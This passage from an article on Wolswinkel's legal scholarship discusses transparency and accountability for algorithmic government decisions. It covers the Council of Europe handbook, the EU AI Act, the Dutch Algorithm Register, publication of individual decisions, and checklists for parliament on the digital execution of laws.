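Wolswinkel also doubted whether rights for individuals were sufficient. The handbook covers the relationship between an authority and a citizen, and it gives the citizen the right to be heard, to get reasons and to appeal. Few citizens can investigate a computer system, however much the authority discloses. He thought other forms of accountability might also be necessary, but he did not choose one. The literature he reviewed included proposals for an independent body of statistical experts and for outside review of a system before an authority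 uses it.

This conclusion rests more on the literature than on the survey. The questionnaire did not ask whether citizens had managed to use their rights, and the ministries that answered are part of the governments that run the systems. The conclusion is still plausible, and the Dutch experience supports it. The litigants in the AERIUS cases needed the court to order disclosure before they could dispute the calculation.

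### The revised handbook

The committee approved the study for publication on 24 November 2022. By then a small working group had met once to revise the handbook, and it met three more times before the end of September 2023. Its members came from Estonia, Poland and Switzerland, from the research organisations Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch, and from the European Law Institute. The Council of Europe's *Composition of the limited working group of CDCJ on administration* (2022) lists two other law professors, Nadja Braun Binder and Lucie Cluzel-Métayer, as consultants, but not Wolswinkel. But the group's terms of reference made a comparative report the basis of its work, and the Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2023) for the last meeting includes his study among the working documents.

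The new edition of the Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), which the committee adopted in December 2023, has passages on algorithms under most of the principles, as Wolswinkel had recommended. Under the new edition, authorities should generally avoid fully automated decisions where they have discretion. This resembles the German rule but lacks its exact conditions. Authorities should explain the logic of the particular decision as well as that of the algorithm, because a generic description of how the system works is not adequate. If a decision significantly affects a person's rights or interests, that person should be able to ask for a human to take or review it. If a review of an automated penalty reveals an error, the authority should also correct the algorithm so that the error doesn't recur.

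Some of the new advice applies even when no individual has complained. Authorities should assess the impact of a system before and during its use, and the handbook encourages them to list their systems in a public directory, such as the Dutch algorithm register. They should also help researchers study the systems. An authority that buys software from a company remains liable for the decisions made with it and still has to give reasons for them.

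The new edition also discusses chatbots, which Wolswinkel's survey had barely covered. People should be able to rely on a chatbot's advice as far as national law allows, and should have a remedy if it misinforms them and they acted in good faith.

The revision made less use of two of his other points. Wolswinkel had discussed, under the principle on representation and assistance, how a citizen without technical knowledge could match the authority, but the new edition doesn't mention algorithms under that principle. He had also observed that the handbook worked from the top down, from Council of Europe texts and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and suggested collecting good rules from the member states. The passages on algorithms under the first sixteen principles cite no national rules, so a reader who wants to write a provision on automated decisions would learn more from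 his study. The handbook isn't binding, and most of its advice on algorithms is worded as what authorities "should" do.

The committee has since planned a feasibility study on whether AI in policing, the courts and border control needs its own legal instrument, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*. A different committee has produced a manual on human rights and AI that focuses on public administration, according to Ombudsman Malta's *Council of Europe publishes manual on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2026).

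### The AI Act and the gap he predicted

In 2022 several governments were waiting for the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed the year before. Wolswinkel warned that it would not cover everything, because the proposal concentrated on "high-risk" systems and authorities would also use others. It also placed most duties on the provider that develops a system and fewer on the authority that uses it. He added that the proposal was already discouraging member states from making their own rules, because EU law obliges them not to legislate against it.

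The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the first part of his prediction held. The strictest general requirements still apply only to high-risk systems, which include certain systems for deciding on benefits or asylum applications. The second part held less well, because although providers still have most of the obligations, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. People can also demand an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

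The gap became wider in one respect than Wolswinkel had reason to expect, because the Commission's proposal defined AI about as broadly as he did, but the adopted Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A computer that applied the town's point score would probably fall outside the Act, even if it decided every hardship grant alone. The applicant would then have to rely on administrative law, and on the GDPR where it applies.

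### The comparison resumes in 2026

The *Italian Journal of Public Law* published a new set of comparative studies in 2026, and this time the Netherlands took part, with a report by Verboeket and van den Brink. The team, led by Ferrari Zumbini, combined a questionnaire with national reports and hypothetical cases (Ferrari Zumbini 2026). The cases address the main weakness of the 2022 survey. Lawyers in every country have to work out what would happen to the same applicant, so the results depend much less on whether a ministry would call its rules "legislation on automated decisions".

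The same journal had already devoted a 2025 special issue to Central and Eastern Europe, which the English-language debate had tended to overlook. Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli (2025) concluded that automated decisions were becoming more central to administration there too. Wolswinkel's survey had been an early exception, since about half of the states that replied were from that region.

In a chapter on the regulatory frameworks, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) found both convergence and lasting differences, which she attributes to administrative culture, regulatory philosophy and politics. She also stresses the role of data infrastructure and of systems that can exchange data, which the 2022 questionnaire did not cover. Conticelli (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that people may have weaker procedural protection when AI is involved than when a civil servant handles the whole procedure, and that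 scholars and leading court rulings now widely accept this. If she is right, the Swedish solution is harder to defend, because the same formal safeguards would protect people less when a computer makes the decision.

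## Opening government decisions and algorithms to inspection

The Dutch government launched the Algorithm Register, a public list in which authorities describe the algorithms they use, on 21 December 2022, according to Digital Government's *Algorithms*. Less than a month earlier, a Council of Europe committee had approved Wolswinkel's survey, in which he doubted that rights for individuals were enough. People can use the register without having a case of their own. An entry gives a short description of the system, its status, the impact assessments the authority carried out and the date of the last change. In Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*, for example, the city describes the system it uses for parking checks.

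On 5 June 2026 the register held 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had 69 descriptions and Rotterdam 28. Some organisations had joined without publishing any, including Vlaardingen, the town in the 2016 gaming-hall ruling. The government has announced a legal duty to publish, but the Algorithm Register's introduction still describes publication as voluntary and the list as incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't show that an authority uses no algorithm.

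An entry describes a system in general and doesn't report the outcome of any particular case. Wolswinkel's research since 2023 has concentrated on individual cases.

### Seeing how other cases went

In June 2023 he received two grants, one from NWO and one from Tilburg University, to study how open-government legislation affects decisions in individual cases. The university's grant funds the project "Case-Inclusive Transparency for a Digital and Open Government", which began in July 2023. Tilburg University's research portal lists the project's end date as December 2028, while his staff profile lists 2027.

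In *Public Disclosure of Administrative Decisions in the Netherlands*, Wolswinkel (2024) explains that when the law gives officials some discretion, they can tailor a decision to the case but must also stay consistent with earlier decisions. Citizens can hardly check this consistency, because authorities usually send a decision only to the people directly involved. Authorities do publish the general rule and let people see their own file. These guarantees work when the outcome follows from the rule, but they are not enough when the official has a choice, because consistency then depends on what happened in other people's cases.

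The applicant for a hardship grant whose case went to the stricter official had the same problem. Publishing decisions lets the applicant see how others fared and, unlike the right to fixed steps from the 2020 lecture, leaves the official's discretion in place. It therefore suits cases in which fixed steps work badly. It also extends Wolswinkel's earlier concern with openness towards competing applicants to people who aren't competing.

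Wolswinkel expects publication to change the procedure itself, because applicants could cite earlier decisions in their favour. The official might then have to look at the applications or expert advice behind those decisions and explain in the new decision why the applicant's case is different. Wolswinkel presents this as a possibility to investigate, since authorities first have to publish enough decisions to compare.

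The Dutch Open Government Act has been in force since May 2022, but its duty to publish individual decisions has not taken effect. Wolswinkel (2026) reports in *Beschikkingen in beeld* ("Decisions in the spotlight") that the government does not expect it to take effect in 2027. Under this duty, authorities will have to publish these decisions on their own initiative within two weeks, either in full or in a searchable overview. An overview must give each decision's legal basis, legal effect, conditions, duration, date and, where privacy allows, recipient.

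### A refused terrace

In a hypothetical case, a café owner applies for a terrace permit. The town refuses because too little pavement would remain for pedestrians, although its ordinance only requires "sufficient" room. In the algorithm register, she reads that a program calculates the remaining width from a digital map and flags every application that leaves less than 1.80 metres. An official then decides. She now knows to check the program's measurement, but she still doesn't know what officials usually do with flagged applications.

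Suppose the town also publishes the full text of its ten latest terrace permits. Six of the terraces left more than 1.80 metres. The other four left between 1.50 and 1.70 metres, as hers would have, and each of those permits required the owner to take in the tables on market days. She learns that officials do approve flagged applications, with a standard condition that nobody offered her. She can object and ask why her case is different. The town then has to give a reason, which may be a good one, for example that her street is the main route to a school.

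An overview would have been less useful to her, because it would have listed the market-day condition but would not have had to include the pavement width or the official's reasons.

All ten published decisions are approvals, because the Act exempts refusals from the duty to publish, so she cannot tell from them how many applications the town refused. She has a strong argument if the town received five applications for narrow pavements and refused only hers, but if it received forty and refused thirty-six, the four permits may be rare exceptions.

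The legislature explained that a refusal changes nobody's rights, which removes the main reason for publishing it. Wolswinkel points out that this is almost the only passage in the legislative history on why individual decisions should be public, and that it implies other reasons without naming them. Elsewhere, the history gives the example of a company that wants to know whether inspectors applied the same standards to similar companies. The exemption is hard to defend for that kind of comparison, which requires the unsuccessful cases as well as the successful ones.

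### Privacy, volume and old mistakes

Refusals are one of 21 types of decision that the Act exempts. Most of the other exemptions protect privacy or business secrets, such as those for tax and social benefit decisions and for subsidies to private individuals. An authority may still choose to publish exempt decisions of this kind after weighing the interests involved. The duty to publish will therefore have the least effect in the fields where van Eck and colleagues found that computers already made most of the decisions.

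For decisions that the duty does cover, Wolswinkel recommends an "open by design" approach. The authority drafts each decision so that software can replace the personal details, and no official has to black them out afterwards. This should work well for decisions about terraces. It would work less well for hardship grants, because the facts that make two families' situations comparable, such as an illness, a divorce and a particular debt, are often the facts by which neighbours would recognise the families.

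The number of decisions is another obstacle, since Dutch authorities take millions a year. People can compare them only if they can find the relevant ones, and many decisions lack metadata, the labels that record such things as the type of permit and the date. Wolswinkel wants authorities to adopt standard metadata. Researchers can group court judgments by the earlier judgments they cite, but he notes that this method isn't available for decisions nobody has published, so a computer has to compare their content. He considers these decisions suitable for automatic processing because the law imposes similar requirements on all of them, so they tend to have a similar structure.

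His 2024 paper does not consider that the earlier decisions may have been wrong. An applicant who compares her case with ten others can discover that the authority departed from its practice, but not that the practice itself was unlawful. In the childcare benefits scandal, a parent who had to repay everything after a small error might have found many parents in the same position and concluded that the demand was normal. A journalist or member of parliament reading the same decisions together would have been more likely to see the problem. Earlier decisions may also have been too lenient. Dutch courts do not normally oblige an authority to repeat an error, so the town could tell the café owner that the four narrow terraces should never have had permits.

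This also complicates a hope expressed in *Decisions under the public eye* (2026), an essay published by Open State Foundation, a Dutch organisation that promotes open government data. In it, the project team suggests that published decisions could become a new source of law, next to legislation and court rulings. Courts have established ways of deciding which of their rulings to follow and when to depart from them, but officials who handle terrace permits have much less guidance, and most did not write their decisions with later cases in mind.

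### What authorities publish now

For the 2024 paper, Wolswinkel examined three regulators that already published decisions. Early that year he counted 9,910 decisions on the consumer and markets authority's website, 279 on the financial markets authority's website and 123 enforcement decisions on the website of the gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit. Special statutes oblige the first two to publish certain sanctions, but the gambling regulator published its sanctions without such an obligation. The government's central portal held only 117 licensing decisions, most of them older than the Open Government Act.

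He also found that the regulators' websites did not show which decisions were missing, which he considered a serious weakness. As the terrace example shows, readers who don't know what was left out can't tell whether an apparent pattern is real or results from which decisions were published.

He had chosen the three regulators because they had a record of publishing, so he could conclude little from them about government as a whole. *Beschikkingen in beeld* covers 509 authorities, from ministries to municipalities and water boards. Wolswinkel carried out the study with the Open State Foundation and the research institute Centerdata. In the autumn of 2025 they collected decisions that were public that year, regardless of when the authority had first published them. They had to separate actual decisions from documents that only looked like them. The government's site for official announcements,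 for example, lists 3.7 million "decisions" since 2014, but many of these lack the decision's full text. Some authorities had an empty web page for decisions.

The team found at least 46,033 published decisions. Of the 509 authorities, 88 (17.3%) published decisions in some form, and only 37 (7.3%) published the full text of at least some of them. The report focuses on the authorities that do well, an approach Wolswinkel calls "naming and faming". He hopes good examples will reassure authorities that are afraid to start.

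The report also covers why only some authorities publish. Some do so because the law requires it. Among the rest, regular publication usually goes together with a written policy, and Wolswinkel concludes that such a policy seems to be necessary. He advises authorities to adopt one. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is limited, because an authority that already wants to publish is also more likely to write a policy. The team designed its method for use in later years, with 2025 as the baseline. Repeating the count could show whether authorities begin to publish after adopting a policy.

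Even published decisions can be hard to find. Authorities tend to put them on a page about the Open Government Act, since that is the law they have in mind. The café owner would look under "terraces" or "permits", so Wolswinkel recommends putting them there.

### Advising Amsterdam and Rotterdam

From November 2022 to March 2023, Wolswinkel, Noorman, de Groot and Taylor independently assessed Amsterdam's framework for managing algorithms. Tilburg University lists the project but not its findings. In a separate study of the framework, the city's audit office recommended a single definition of "algorithm", more practical rules, a feasibility test for proposed algorithms, and regular evaluation. The city executive accepted these recommendations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam.

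Rotterdam, too, had used different definitions at different times, according to *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering*, an evaluation for the city by Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues (2023). It had recently settled on one from the Ministry of Justice and Security, which covers only formulas and models that run on a computer. A score sheet that officials fill in by hand is an algorithm by Wolswinkel's 2020 definition, but not by Rotterdam's. The narrower definition is more practical for a register, which would otherwise have to include every checklist that officials use.

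In July 2023 Rotterdam's internal register contained 33 applications of algorithms, of which the city had published six. It had classified seven of the 33 as high-risk and published only one of those. Wieringa and colleagues also thought the city was wrong to place its Algorithm Advisory Board alongside the internal auditors, as a final check on the use of algorithms.

Wolswinkel joined this board on 14 May 2024. Under its founding regulation (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2022), the board has five to seven members and advises the city executive, on request or on its own initiative, about developing, buying and using algorithms. The executive does not have to follow the advice, which may be why the auditors' role was a poor fit for the board. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Leden Algorithm Advisory Board* lists earlier members, including Marlies van Eck, whose research with Bovens and Zouridis had shown how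 much power the designers of such systems have.

### Questions for parliament

Designers have that power partly because legislatures leave choices to them, a problem on which Wolswinkel has advised both houses of the Dutch parliament. He wrote his 2021 position paper for an expert meeting of the Senate's justice committee on 12 October (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2021). The experts were asked, among other things, whether the General Administrative Law Act needed an update and whether the legislative process had to change so that a law could go directly into a computer system (Eerste Kamer, 2021). Wolswinkel later addressed the legislative process with Corien Prins, a legal scholar at Tilburg and the WRR, the government's scientific advisory council.

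Prins and Wolswinkel (2024), in *Digitale uitvoering van wetgeving*, wrote for the House of Representatives about the digital execution of laws, and published a journal article on the same framework in April 2025. They observe that a statute seldom specifies how computers will carry it out, so members can easily overlook the subject. They add that the developers who settle what its vague terms mean sometimes work for private companies. Prins and Wolswinkel propose five questions for members to ask about a bill, in substance these:

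1. What is the added value of carrying out the law digitally?
2. Is the law drafted well enough for that?
3. Does the system leave room for interpretation and for the law's balance of rights and duties?
4. Are the weak points of the system, their consequences and the remedies clear?
5. Will it be possible to check afterwards how the system carried out the law?

The second question covers the danger that vague terms in a law leave the choices to programmers, and the danger that strict rules are applied without exceptions, such as a hardship clause, which programmers also have to build in. The fourth includes what happens to citizens when a system fails or they can't cope with it. For the fifth, the authority must keep records of how it turned the rules into code and which data it used to train an algorithm. Prins and Wolswinkel suggest that the AERIUS duty could help here, because an authority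 that documents its choices for people in a lawsuit can give the same documents to parliament.

They add five questions about procedure. Members should ask whether anyone translated the bill into code while preparing it, and may insist that this be done. Members should also ask whether anyone has tested the systems, whether the check on the bill's technical drafting was serious, how the government used advice on digital execution, and what each amendment would mean for the software.

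Translating rules into code early addresses the problem of the programmer who left medical costs out of the hardship score. If the council had seen the score before voting on the scheme, it could have noticed the omission and decided for itself whether to count those costs. This works for rules that people write, but with a trained model the legislature would have to rely more on testing and on checks afterwards.

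Both houses of parliament have used the work. In *Digitale rechtsstaat* (2025), House members Kathmann and Six Dijkstra reported that the House had too little insight into how laws become code. They had commissioned the factsheet along with two others, and the authors explained their views at a briefing on 11 February 2025. The two members then drew up a "Digital test" of ten questions, based partly on these factsheets. One question is whether anyone has turned the bill into if-then rules and tested the resulting code.

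The Senate's checklist of May 2025, *Lijst met vragen en aandachtspunten bij de beoordeling van wetgeving*, cites the factsheet five times and reprints its five procedural questions in full. It includes a drafting question about whether the bill limits the number of vague terms. This covers only part of Prins and Wolswinkel's point, although a separate question covers whether authorities can depart from an automated outcome in special circumstances. Both lists are optional aids for members voting on a bill.

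In her 2026 lecture, Lokin noted that Prins and Wolswinkel do not define "digital execution". Her own definition covers both the decisions and the websites and apps through which citizens claim their rights. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra had already suggested how members could recognise the bills concerned, by looking for decisions about citizens' rights or duties that affect a large group, or for fields where automation is already common. Lokin is more concerned that execution formally comes up in the Dutch legislative process only after the policy and the text have taken shape. A member who asks to see the code before the vote may therefore find that nobody has written it yet.
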